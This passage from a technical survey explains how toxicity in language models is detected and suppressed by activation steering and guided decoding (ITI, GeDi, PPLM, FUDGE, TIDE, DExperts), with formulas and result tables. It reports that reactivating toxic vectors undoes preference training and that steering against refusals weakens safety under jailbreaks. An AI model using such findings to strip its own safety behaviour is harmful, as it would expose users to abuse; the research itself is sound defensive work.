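Here $x$ is the residual stream as it enters a layer, $z_h$ is the ordinary output of head $h$ in that layer, and the matrix $Q_h$ converts the head's short vector to the full length of the residual stream. The vector $d_h$ is the head's direction, which is zero for heads outside the best $K$. The strength $\alpha$ is how many standard deviations the program shifts the head's output. The added term is the same at every token, so a developer can write it into the model's weights once, and the steered model runs as fast as the original.

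ITI can suppress friendly slang along with abuse, as an example with a head that outputs only two numbers shows. Suppose that the second number rises with slang, whether friendly or hostile, so the slang direction is $u = (0, 1)$. Suppose also that the model represents abuse partly as slang, so that abuse moves the output by $(4, 3)$. The toxicity direction is then $v = (0.8, 0.6)$, and $v \cdot u = 0.6$. ITI moves the output in the opposite direction, so if $\alpha\sigma$ is 5, it adds $(-4, -3)$ whether or not the text is abusive.

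| Text | Head output before | Head output after |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | (4, 3) | (0, 0) |
| Friendly, with slang | (0, 3) | (−4, 0) |
| Friendly, formal | (0, 0) | (−4, −3) |

The abusive text ends up where friendly, formal text normally sits, as intended. But the friendly text loses its slang, and the formal text moves to activations that the head might never produce by itself, so the later layers could respond unpredictably.

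Badly chosen examples can cause the same overlap. If the toxic examples happen to contain more slang than the harmless ones, the difference of means will include slang even in a model that represents the two concepts separately. Better-matched examples fix that, but they don't help when the overlap is in the model, as it is here. A researcher who knew about the slang could change only the first number, which would move the abusive text to (0, 3), the position of friendly slang. But a real head has far more than two dimensions, and nobody has a list of all the concepts that need protecting. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* measures this kind of overlap in models trained on different amounts of toxic text.

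### What ITI did for truthfulness

Li and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The model often answered wrongly, but a probe on its activations could tell true answers from false ones about 40 percentage points more often than the model gave true answers. The probe on the best attention head reached 83.3% accuracy, while probes on many other heads were no better than chance.

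The best-known result of inference-time intervention (ITI) is for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. ITI raised Alpaca's combined score for truthful and informative answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. LLaMA-7B improved less, from 30.5% to 42.3%.

The choice of direction mattered a good deal. Steering along the difference of means gave the 42.3%, while the probes' own weights, trained to tell true from false, reached only 34.8%, and a random direction reached 31.2%. So the direction that best separates two kinds of text is not necessarily the best one for changing what the model writes. Li and colleagues also trained a second probe at right angles to the first, and it still did better than chance, so a single direction does not capture everything the head encodes about truth.

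Steering had drawbacks even in this first study. Stronger steering made the model answer "I have no comment" more often. At the setting that gave 42.3%, its average prediction loss on ordinary web text rose from 2.16 to 2.41, equivalent to a 28% rise in perplexity.

### A toxicity direction in GPT-2, before and after preference training

A model could represent truthfulness clearly and toxicity badly. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for a representation of toxicity in GPT-2 medium. They trained a probe on the last layer's residual stream, rather than on individual heads, using Jigsaw's toxicity-labeled comments. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly.

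They then searched for the weights that push the residual stream in the probe's direction. These lie in the MLP blocks, which make up the other half of each layer. An MLP block computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $f$ is a fixed function. Each vector $v_i$ is a stored weight vector that makes certain words more likely. The block adds a lot of $v_i$ when the residual stream $x$ matches the key $k_i$, and little when it doesn't. GPT-2 medium has about 98,000 such vectors, and Lee and colleagues collected the 128 that pointed most nearly in the toxic direction. One of them promotes swear words. Another promotes "idiots", "stupid" and "smug", and a third "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward". "The toxicity direction" is therefore a simplification, since GPT-2 has a bundle of related directions for different kinds of abuse.

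Lee and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 uses toxic directions when it writes, which a probe's accuracy alone can't show. They subtracted toxic vectors from the last layer while the model continued 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that are especially likely to produce toxic text. Subtracting the probe's direction cut the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245, and subtracting one of the MLP vectors cut it to 0.305. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to between 23 and 24.

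Next, Lee and colleagues detoxified the same model by training it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred continuation relative to a rejected one. They made 24,576 pairs of continuations, using their probe to steer GPT-2 itself into generating the toxic half. After training on about 6,000 of these pairs, the model had a toxicity score of 0.208 and a perplexity of 23.3.

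DPO barely changed the weights. Every parameter had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, and the toxic vectors $v_i$ all remained. But many tiny changes across different layers together moved the residual stream $x$ away from the keys $k_i$, so the block added less of each toxic vector. When Lee and colleagues reactivated the vectors, the model produced toxic text again.

A model that seldom writes toxic text may therefore still contain everything ITI needs. The finding also helps explain why further training on harmless text left self-debiasing almost as effective as before. It doesn't extend to models pretrained on filtered data, though, because DPO started from a model that had already learned the toxic vectors. GPT-2 medium is also a small model, and the DPO training was short. Longer training might change the vectors themselves.

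### Finding the direction with a toxic prompt

ITI gets its direction from labelled texts. Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Detoxifying Language Models via Toxification Reversal*, got theirs from a prompt, much as self-debiasing does. For every new token, their program first runs the model on two versions of the text so far. One begins with a sentence announcing that the text is toxic and negative, the other with a sentence announcing that it is polite and positive. For each head, the program takes the difference between the outputs at the last token, $v^-$ for the toxic version and $v^+$ for the polite one. It then runs the model on the original text and subtracts that difference from the head's ordinary output $v$:

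$$v_{\text{new}} = v - \lambda\,(v^- - v^+)$$

The factor $\lambda$ is larger for heads that react strongly to the two prefixes and for heads whose ordinary output already resembles their output for the toxic prefix. Finally, the program rescales the new outputs to their original overall length. No one has to choose heads or label any text, and the direction adapts to each sentence. However, the method needs three runs of the model for each token, while ITI needs one.

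Leong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 large with 9,907 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives the toxicity probability for each kind of prompt, as judged by a classifier they trained themselves. They gave self-debiasing the same toxic prefix as their own method. Perplexity here measures how well the larger GPT2-XL predicts the continuations of harmless prompts.

| Method | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts | Perplexity |
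|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 38.2% | 84.2% | 11.3 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 32.3% | 80.6% | 13.2 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 20.3% | 65.5% | 21.1 |
| Toxification reversal | 17.5% | 62.5% | 13.1 |

On harmless prompts, toxification reversal removed over three times as much toxicity as self-debiasing with $\lambda = 10$, at about the same perplexity. Both methods use much the same toxic prompt, so most of the advantage probably comes from changing activations instead of word probabilities. Self-debiasing barely changes the probabilities of words that were already unlikely, but the toxic prefix may still clearly change the activations.

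DExperts, which steers with two extra fine-tuned models, did even better on the classifier's scores, with 10.0% on harmless prompts. Leong and colleagues suspect that the classifier underestimated DExperts' toxicity, since they often found its toxic output misclassified as harmless. Three graduate students compared small samples of continuations and judged toxification reversal less toxic than DExperts in 18.8% of comparisons, more toxic in 9.4%, and tied in the rest. Agreement among the students was only fair, so this is weak evidence for a difference in either direction.

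Leong and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on what the model learned in pretraining. The toxic prefix can bring out only the kinds of toxicity that the model learned to associate with the prefix's words, and the method can suppress only those kinds. They warn that it may miss other harmful content and may not suit small models. Schick and colleagues proposed the same dependence for self-debiasing, but neither group tested it by varying the training data.

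### Choosing heads by their effect

Probe accuracy shows how much a head reveals about toxicity, but a head can reveal it without influencing the output. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, choose heads by an estimate of their causal effect instead. Their measure is the probability of necessity and sufficiency, which for a feature $Z$ and a label $Y$ is

$$\text{PNS} = P\big(Y(Z \neq z) \neq y,\; Y(Z = z) = y\big)$$

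The score is the probability that the text would be toxic if the head had a certain output and would not be toxic otherwise. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same text, so Wang and colleagues estimate a lower bound from recorded activations. A linear model predicts toxicity from each head's output and a summary of all the heads, which stands in for shared influences such as topic. "Causal" is too strong a word for this score because the activations were recorded without intervening on the heads, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to have fully identified cause and effect.

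They compared the method with standard ITI on four instruction-tuned models. One test used toxic sentences with human rewrites from the ParaDetox dataset. Two others used machine-paraphrased sentences from ToxiGen and from a collection of implicit hate speech. The table gives average scores from the open classifier Detoxify, where lower is better.

| Model | ToxiGen: none | ToxiGen: ITI | ToxiGen: CausalDetox | ParaDetox: none | ParaDetox: ITI | ParaDetox: CausalDetox |
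|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.250 | 0.208 | 0.183 | 0.475 | 0.379 | 0.364 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.178 | 0.164 | 0.139 | 0.387 | 0.358 | 0.348 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.159 | 0.133 | 0.121 | 0.310 | 0.283 | 0.248 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.256 | 0.173 | 0.152 | 0.456 | 0.435 | 0.381 |

ITI lowered toxicity in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, and CausalDetox lowered it further each time. Most of the reductions were modest. ITI cut the toxicity score by 5% to 41%, and CausalDetox by 10% to 49%. Two people also rated a sample of 60 texts from LLaMA-3-8B without knowing which method had produced them. The average toxicity rating was 0.240 without steering, 0.203 with ITI and 0.184 with CausalDetox. The difference between the two methods is equivalent to about one text in a sample this small.

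Much larger reductions in toxicity are possible, but they make the text less fluent. When Wang and colleagues steered 72 heads of LLaMA-3-8B at double the usual strength, its toxicity on ParaDetox fell to 0.011. Perplexity more than doubled, from 13.0 to 29.9, and the fluency rating given by a second language model fell from 1.47 to 0.45. With Mistral-7B, raising $\alpha$ from 2 to 5 on 18 heads lowered toxicity from 0.289 to 0.046 but raised perplexity from 9.5 to 71.8.

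A fixed direction also applies the same correction to every kind of abuse. Wang and colleagues instead built a new direction for each input from the most similar labelled examples. On ToxiGen, this lowered LLaMA-3-8B's toxicity from 0.183 to 0.173, but perplexity rose from 13.0 to 14.8.

### Steering only some of the tokens

ITI pushes at every token. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) asked whether this is necessary. They found their direction with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many features, few of which are active at once. They picked the features more active on toxic texts than on neutral ones, combined them into one direction, and steered a single middle layer. At each token, they applied the push at random with probability $p$.

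On RealToxicityPrompts, steering half of the tokens in Llama-3.1-8B kept over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. One likely reason is that each steered token stays in the text and influences those that follow, so a sentence that starts politely tends to continue politely. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, perplexity and repetition both rose steadily with the share of steered tokens, $p$, so skipping tokens preserved some fluency. Eshraghi and colleagues measured toxicity with an automatic classifier and had no human ratings. They also found, in a test that steered text towards fear, that the best strength increases as $p$ falls, so part of the fluency benefit may come from weakening steering that was stronger than necessary.

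### Side effects that fluency scores miss

Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) report the newest toxicity results in *Steering by Influence*. They argue that existing methods' averages over labelled examples mix in unrelated concepts and depend too much on a few tokens. They tested two methods, AcT and LinEAS, that rescale and shift each activation so that activations from toxic text resemble those from harmless text. They then made a version of each that gives more weight to the examples that contribute most to the model's representation of toxicity. The table shows the share of RealToxicityPrompts continuations that a language model judged toxic, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice general-knowledge exam where guessing gives 25%.

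| Method | Gemma-2-2B: toxic | Gemma-2-2B: MMLU | Llama-3.2-3B: toxic | Llama-3.2-3B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10.7% | 55.0% | 12.3% | 56.2% |
| AcT | 1.6% | 52.4% | 7.1% | 51.7% |
| AcT, weighted | 1.6% | 43.8% | 6.4% | 27.6% |
| LinEAS | 4.1% | 52.0% | 4.7% | 55.4% |
| LinEAS, weighted | 3.4% | 52.0% | 3.9% | 55.4% |

Weighted LinEAS cut toxicity by about two thirds in both models and lowered their MMLU scores by at most three points, so steering can work well. But weighted AcT reduced Llama's MMLU score almost to the level of guessing. The perplexity of the text Llama generated rose only from 25.1 to 27.8, so the damage would not have been visible from perplexity alone.

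Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, found a side effect that even a knowledge exam doesn't detect. They steered chat models to stop refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Steering with the difference of means made Llama-3.1-8B more willing to help and lowered its safety score on plainly harmful requests only from 0.97 to 0.93. But when they put jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) before the harmful requests, steering lowered the score from 0.55 to 0.27. All five steering methods reduced safety under jailbreaks on all four models.

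One of the five methods first removes from the steering direction whatever it shares with the direction for genuine refusal, much like the repair in the slang example. It still lost nearly as much, falling from 0.55 to 0.30. Goyal and Daumé suggest that this happens because a harmful request with a jailbreak in front produces activations close to those of a harmless one, so a push that makes the model help with harmless requests also makes it help with disguised harmful ones. Detoxification pushes away from harm and not towards compliance, so it needn't have this effect, but researchers have seldom looked for effects of this kind. According to Goyal and Daumé, the original ITI study checked whether the text stayed coherent but did not test related behaviours or adversarial prompts.

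Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) stress-tested ITI in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, though not on toxicity. They fixed the steering strength once, then checked whether the method controls the target behaviour, whether the model keeps its general abilities, and whether control survives changes to the prompt. On a multiple-choice test of refusal, ITI failed all three checks on all four models.

This is less serious than it sounds. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, ITI raised accuracy on the refusal test from 66% to 82% but still failed the check on control, because that check also requires steady results across inputs. All its failures on changed prompts came when Ding and colleagues encoded the prompt in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. The steered models gave the right answer a probability of about 0.5, as if guessing between two options. Models of this size can probably read very little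 Base64 with or without steering. Also, ITI's main precaution is to change only selected heads, but the benchmark adds each method's vector to the whole residual stream at one layer. The loss of general ability is harder to dismiss, because a competing method with the same set-up passed that check on all four models.

### Labelled examples and something for them to find

ITI needs labelled examples and a model whose activations already distinguish toxic text from other text. The labels are easier to obtain. Li and colleagues could locate heads and directions for truthfulness with as few as 40 examples, and adding more soon stopped helping. Jigsaw's labelled comments are public, and toxification reversal needs no labels. A developer who has filtered the pretraining data can still collect toxic examples afterwards and run the finished model on them.

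But these examples only help choose among directions that training has already produced. If a clean model had no representation of toxicity, its probes would score near chance and the direction they gave would be more or less arbitrary. ITI would then probably do little good or harm, since the random direction in the truthfulness experiment moved the score by less than one point and barely changed the model's predictions. It is likely to do more damage when a model's representation of toxicity is mixed with something else.

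Even an accurate probe on a clean model might be detecting an angry tone or rare words rather than toxicity, in which case steering along its direction would remove those instead. Lee and colleagues found stronger evidence in GPT-2, where subtracting the toxicity direction made the model's text less toxic and raised its perplexity only slightly.

Even a genuine representation of a behaviour may be the wrong kind for steering. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the steering procedure fixed and changed only which texts and token positions they took activations from. They tried to make chat models mention a topic, adopt a style, refuse, or talk nonsense. Activations from the end of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, just before the model would begin its answer, gave an average success rate of 47.6%. Activations from answers that already showed the behaviour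 gave only about 20%. Apparently, a representation of what the model is about to do is more useful for steering than a record of what has already happened.

ITI on toxic comments uses activations from text that is already toxic. Toxification reversal uses activations from just before the next word, under a prompt that calls for toxicity, so it resembles the more successful recipe. The parallel is only suggestive, because Ye and colleagues tested how to produce a behaviour, not suppress one, and used no base models. If the parallel holds, a clean model that can recognise an insult but has not learned to write one would be a harder case for toxification reversal than for ITI.

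Training after pretraining can also supply a missing representation of toxicity or sharpen a muddled one. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned selected heads of LLaMA-3-8B on labelled text to concentrate its representation of toxicity in them. Steering 36 of these heads then lowered toxicity on ToxiGen to 0.169, compared with 0.183 without the fine-tuning, while perplexity stayed at 13.0. LLaMA-3-8B surely had some representation of toxicity already, so this result shows only that training can sharpen an existing one. To use this method on a model pretrained on filtered text, the developer would have to bring back some of the toxic text that the filter had removed.

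## GeDi: a small labelled model that scores every next word

A developer who has filtered toxic text out of the pretraining data can train a second model on such text instead of putting it back into the base model. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) trained a small language model on comments that people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic, then used it to guide a larger model that they left unchanged. The name is short for "generative discriminator", because the small model, or guide, is a text generator used as a classifier.

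### Scoring the whole vocabulary in two runs

The guide is a class-conditional model, which means that it predicts text given a label. Each training comment is preceded by its label, so the guide learns which words tend to follow each label. GeDi uses the guide only to score possible next words and generates the text with the base model, because text generated by the guide under the non-toxic label would read like website comments from a small model.

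At every step, the program runs the guide twice on the text so far, once with each label. Each run gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Bayes' rule turns these into the probability that a text $x_{1:t}$, ending in a given candidate token, belongs to the class $c$:

$$P(c \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{P(c)\prod_{j=1}^{t} P(x_j \mid x_{<j}, c)}{\sum_{c'} P(c')\prod_{j=1}^{t} P(x_j \mid x_{<j}, c')}$$

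The sum in the denominator runs over both classes. An ordinary classifier would have to process a separate text for each candidate, which for GPT-2 means about 50,000 texts per step. The formula also cancels whatever the two classes have in common. Phrases typical of internet comments are likely under both labels, so GeDi doesn't push the base model towards the style of those comments.

The program then combines this score with the base model's own probability:

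$$P_\omega(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) \propto P_{\text{base}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \; P(c \mid x_{1:t})^{\omega}$$

Here $c$ is the non-toxic class, and the exponent $\omega$ sets the strength of the guidance. Suppose the two classes are equally common and the base model is choosing between an insult and a harmless word as the first word of a text. The guide gives the insult a probability of 0.02 under "non-toxic" and 0.18 under "toxic", so the insult's probability of being non-toxic is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.18), or 0.1.

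| Token | Guide, "non-toxic" | Guide, "toxic" | Chance of non-toxic | Base model | Result, ω = 1 | Result, ω = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.007 |
| Harmless word | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.993 |

When $\omega$ is 2, the insult's weight is 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.002, and the harmless word's weight is 0.8 × 0.6² = 0.288. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 lowers the insult's probability from 0.2 to about 0.007.

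GeDi compares the two class probabilities by their ratio, so unlike self-debiasing it also works on rare words. If an insult has a probability of 0.001 under "non-toxic" and 0.010 under "toxic", GeDi calculates a 0.09 chance that it is non-toxic. With $\omega$ set to 2, GeDi then reduces the insult's probability about thirtyfold relative to a neutral word.

The formula needs a correction for longer texts. If each of 20 tokens is twice as likely under "non-toxic", the odds that the text is harmless are $2^{20}$, about a million to one. The insult in the example would divide those odds by only nine, leaving them above 100,000 to one. Every candidate, even the insult, would then score close to 1, so the guide would have almost no effect on the choice. Krause and colleagues therefore normalize the probabilities by the length of the text, so that the score reflects the average evidence per token.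 This also weakens the influence of any single token, which helps explain their high default $\omega$ of 30.

The program then filters the candidates. It ranks them by their chance of being non-toxic and keeps them from the top down until their combined weighted probability reaches a threshold $\rho$. It also keeps any other token whose chance of being non-toxic is above a second threshold, $\tau$, and deletes the rest. In the example, the harmless word ranks first and holds over 99% of the weighted probability, so the filter would remove the insult at any ordinary threshold.

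### Training the guide to write and to classify

A class-conditional model can become good at predicting comments while paying little attention to the label, since most words in a comment have nothing to do with toxicity. Krause and colleagues therefore mixed two training losses. The generative loss is the usual one for a language model, averaged over $N$ comments of lengths $T_i$ with labels $c_i$:

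$$L_g = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log P(x_t^{(i)} \mid x_{<t}^{(i)}, c_i)$$

The discriminative loss applies Bayes' rule to each complete comment and penalizes the guide for giving the correct label a low probability:

$$L_d = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(c_i \mid x^{(i)}_{1:T_i})$$

The total loss is $\lambda L_g + (1-\lambda)L_d$. When $\lambda$ is 1, the guide learns only to predict text. When $\lambda$ is lower, training also makes the two sets of predictions differ more wherever that helps to identify the label, but they then fit real comments somewhat less well.

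### Detoxifying GPT2-XL

To test detoxification, Krause and colleagues trained a guide with 345 million parameters on Jigsaw's toxicity-labelled comments and used it to steer GPT2-XL, which is more than four times as large. Human raters scored the toxicity of the output from 1 (lowest) to 3. GPT2-XL averaged 1.45 unsteered, 1.17 with a guide trained on both losses ($\lambda = 0.6$), and 1.13 with a guide trained only to predict text. The two guides reduced the excess over the minimum score by roughly 62% and 71%, respectively. Krause and colleagues report no loss of linguistic quality.

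The extra classification loss therefore brought no visible benefit here. The gap of 0.04 is too small to mean much, but training the guide on labelled text was apparently enough for it to provide a usable signal of toxicity, even without training it to classify.

GeDi is also fast. GPT2-XL took 0.060 seconds per token by itself, 0.095 with GeDi, and 3.116 with PPLM, an earlier method that uses gradients. At those speeds, a 20-token continuation takes about two seconds with GeDi and a minute with PPLM.

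### What the guide knows, and from where

GeDi uses only the base model's next-token probabilities. The base model never has to recognise an insult, answer a question or respond to a description of toxicity. GeDi could therefore steer a base model trained on no toxic text in the same way, though such a model would rarely need steering.

The guide's knowledge comes from both the labelled comments and its pretraining. Krause and colleagues started from GPT-2, which was pretrained on the same web text as GPT2-XL. Roughly 4% of the documents in that text are toxic. Some of their other results suggest that this pretraining matters. After training a guide on only four topics, they could steer text towards new topics with a single keyword, whose meaning the guide must have learned in pretraining. They also explain that meaningful label words help because the guide's pretrained embeddings, the vectors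 that represent each word, already encode the words' meaning.

These experiments don't show how well a guide would work if its own pretraining text had been filtered. The labelled comments contain a lot of plain abuse, so I would guess that the guide would at least learn the common insults from them. I am less sure that it would learn rarer or more indirect forms of hostility.

### Harm to minority dialects and to text about minorities

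GeDi also learns the mistakes of the people who labelled its training comments. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four methods on GPT-2 medium: GeDi, PPLM, further training on non-toxic text, and generating ten continuations and keeping the least toxic. All four relied on Jigsaw's Civil Comments, another labelled collection.

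They measured perplexity on harmless tweets in African American English, on versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English, and on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Detoxification raised perplexity on all of them, and raised it most on the tweets by or about minorities. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on White-aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned a minority.

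Xu and colleagues varied GeDi's steering exponent, $\omega$. Without steering, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. Under strong steering, it was almost 400 times as high. That figure exaggerates the difference a reader would notice, because perplexity rises sharply when a model gives a very low probability to a word that does occur, and the exponent produces many such probabilities. At $\omega = 30$, it reduces the probability of a word with a score of 0.5 by a factor of about 240 relative to a word with a score of 0.6. Xu and colleagues had to use $\omega = 0.3$ in their main perplexity comparison because the default made perplexity nearly infinite.

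Their human evaluation doesn't have this problem. Crowdworkers compared continuations from each detoxified model with those from ordinary GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect. All four methods reduced toxicity, but more than 80% of crowdworkers found GeDi's text less on topic than GPT-2's. Crowdworkers preferred GeDi for topicality only half as often on African American English prompts as on White-aligned ones. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the general loss of quality probably comes from training on comments and testing on tweets.

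They trace the difference between groups to the labels. Annotators unfamiliar with African American English often mistake it for abuse, and many toxic comments target minorities, so words for those groups occur disproportionately in the toxic class. Suppose "gay" is three times as likely under "toxic" as under "non-toxic". Its score is then 0.25. With $\omega$ at 2, a base model evenly split between "gay" and a neutral word would choose "gay" only 20% of the time, even in a friendly sentence.

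Xu and colleagues suggest better annotation, and training methods that tolerate biased data, but warn that existing methods are far from perfect. They expect prompt-based control to have similar biases, so a method that uses no labelled data may still be biased.

Welbl and colleagues confirmed the pattern with models trained on filtered text, and noted that perplexity can fail to reveal this kind of harm. They proved that a filter on finished texts raises the loss per token on a text of $n$ tokens by at most $-\ln(\epsilon)/n$ if it accepts any given text with probability at least $\epsilon$. A filter that rejected 99% of texts about women would therefore raise perplexity on a 100-token text by less than 5%, so a small gap in perplexity is poor evidence of fairness, though a large one is still evidence of bias.

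### PPLM: an outside label, read through the base model

PPLM, which Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Plug and Play Language Models*, needs far less training than GeDi. Its toxicity classifier is a single layer with about a thousand parameters per attribute. It can be this small because it takes the base model's hidden states, averaged over the text, as input, so it doesn't have to learn to represent language itself.

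To choose a token, the program computes how the classifier's verdict would change if the activations stored from earlier tokens, $H$, were slightly different. It then shifts them in the direction that makes the desired attribute $a$ more likely:

$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \alpha \frac{\nabla \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H)}{\lVert \nabla \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H) \rVert^{\gamma}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\gamma$ controls how much PPLM evens out large and small gradients. PPLM repeats the update 3 to 10 times for each token, which is why it is so slow. Without constraints, the updates soon produce nonsense that scores well on the classifier. Dathathri and colleagues therefore penalize changes to the next-token probabilities and mix the result with the base model's original predictions.

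They tested detoxification on a GPT-2 with 345 million parameters. With adversarial triggers, strings that other researchers had optimized to provoke racist output, the share of toxic texts fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. The results for ordinary prompts were much less clear. The share fell from 10% to 6% for the prompt "Asians" and from 12% to 4% for "Jews", but rose from 8% to 10% for "Blacks".

Because PPLM reads the base model's hidden states, it might work less well if that model had seen little toxic text. Welbl and colleagues' results allow a direct check, because they pretrained a model on only the 22% of C4 documents with a Perspective API score of 0.05 or lower. The table gives the toxicity probability with PPLM and with their separate BERT classifier, which chooses among finished continuations.

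| Pretraining text | Prompts | No method | PPLM | BERT classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Toxic | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| C4 | Harmless | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Heavily filtered C4 | Toxic | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Heavily filtered C4 | Harmless | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

PPLM's classifier got worse on the filtered model. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.78 to 0.73. Welbl and colleagues warn that such a decline could also hurt self-debiasing. But PPLM removed about the same proportion of toxicity as it did without filtering, with reductions of 10% instead of 13% on toxic prompts and 47% instead of 43% on harmless ones. The small drop in F1 may not be due to the lack of toxic text in the training data, since the filtered model was weaker overall, with a language-modelling loss close to that of an unfiltered model a third of its size.

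The BERT classifier worked at least as well on the filtered model as on the ordinary one, which is expected because the classifier doesn't use the model's internals.

### FUDGE: judging where a sentence is heading

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, also kept the classifier outside the base model. Theirs reads the text so far and predicts whether the finished text will have the desired attribute $a$. The program multiplies this prediction by the base model's probability for each candidate token:

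$$P(x_i \mid x_{<i}, a) \propto P(a \mid x_{1:i}) \; P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

To train the classifier to predict a text's label from its beginning, Yang and Klein cut each labelled training text at every possible point and gave each beginning the label of the full text. A classifier trained this way on toxicity labels could learn that "you are such a" often leads to an insult, and steer the language model away before the insult becomes likely.

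This is GeDi's formula with $\omega$ set to 1. Both methods estimate the probability of the attribute given the beginning of a text, but GeDi derives it from two sets of word predictions, while FUDGE trains a classifier to predict it directly. FUDGE has to score each candidate separately, so it considers only the base model's 200 most likely tokens. Yang and Klein do not raise the classifier's score to a power, because the result would no longer follow from Bayes' rule. They describe GeDi as effective but reliant on several heuristics.

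Yang and Klein did not test FUDGE on toxicity, but one of their experiments suggests that a method can be limited by what its classifiers can learn from the base model's activations. They had GPT-2 medium complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets with a second line in the right metre that rhymed and ended a sentence. FUDGE succeeded in 44% of cases and PPLM in none. PPLM's classifiers for metre and rhyme were very poor, and Yang and Klein suspect that this information is hard to extract from GPT-2's last hidden layer. FUDGE's classifiers read the text, so they could learn distinctions that were not available from the activations.

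Toxicity is evidently much easier to detect in a model's activations than rhyme is, even after heavy filtering of the training data. But if some kind of abuse were as hard to detect in a model trained on filtered data as rhyme is in GPT-2, PPLM would fail on it as it does on rhyme, while FUDGE and GeDi would not.

### Steering with nothing but a toxicity score

The test-time method of Saglam and Kalogerias, which they call TIDE, adjusts the vectors that represent the prompt and needs only a program that returns a toxicity score, such as the Perspective API. Let $X$ be those vectors and $\Phi(X)$ the score of the continuation that the model writes from them. From $N$ copies of $X$ with random noise $U_i$ added, TIDE estimates the direction in which toxicity rises:

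$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Phi(X + \mu U_i) - \Phi(X)}{\mu}\, U_i$$

The constant $\mu$ sets the size of the noise. Changes that raise the score are added to $g$, and changes that lower it are subtracted. The program then takes a step against $g$ and stops once the continuation scores below 0.5. Sixteen noisy copies were enough for Llama 3.1-8B, although each of its token vectors has 4,096 dimensions. The changes are so small that the word nearest each altered vector is still the one in the original prompt.

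Saglam and Kalogerias compared the methods on GPT-2 large with 1,199 especially provocative prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They generated three continuations per prompt at a temperature of 0.1, at which the model nearly always chooses its most likely token. RAD, another method in the comparison, adjusts token probabilities with a separately trained reward model.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
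|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.591 | 63.9% | 4.13 |
| GeDi | 0.297 | 25.0% | 7.46 |
| RAD, moderate strength | 0.209 | 12.0% | 5.50 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 0.3% | 5.53 |

GeDi halved the maximum toxicity, while DExperts lowered it only to 0.527, but GeDi also raised perplexity more than any other method in the table. TIDE's 0.3% is less impressive than it looks, because TIDE keeps adjusting the prompt until the Perspective API returns a score below 0.5, and the same API and cut-off are used to grade the result. Saglam and Kalogerias also graded the texts with Detoxify, and TIDE still had lower toxicity than the other methods at similar perplexity.

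TIDE takes up to about nine seconds per prompt, compared with one second for RAD. At higher temperatures, chance differences between continuations obscure the effect of the noise, so the program has to average over several continuations for each estimate. This averaging requires more runs of the model, but with it, no toxic continuations remained at a temperature of 1.0.

TIDE also needs its scorer whenever the model generates text, whereas GeDi needs labelled comments only once, to train its guide. After the Perspective API closes, a developer using TIDE would need another scorer, and the model's output would then depend on what that scorer rates as toxic.

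## DExperts: subtracting a model trained on toxic comments

GeDi guides the base model with a single model that reads a label, while *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) uses two models. The expert is fine-tuned on comments that people judged harmless, and the anti-expert on comments they judged toxic. As the base model writes, the program adds the expert's score for each possible next word to the base model's and subtracts the anti-expert's. GeDi turns its two sets of predictions into a probability that the text is toxic, but DExperts directly uses the difference between its two models' scores.

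### Three sets of logits

At each step all three models read the same text so far. The base model produces the logits $z_t$, the expert $z_t^+$ and the anti-expert $z_t^-$, and the program samples the next token from

$$\tilde{P}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \text{softmax}\big(z_t + \alpha\,(z_t^+ - z_t^-)\big)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. Because the softmax uses each logit as an exponent, adding logits is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the formula has an equivalent form:

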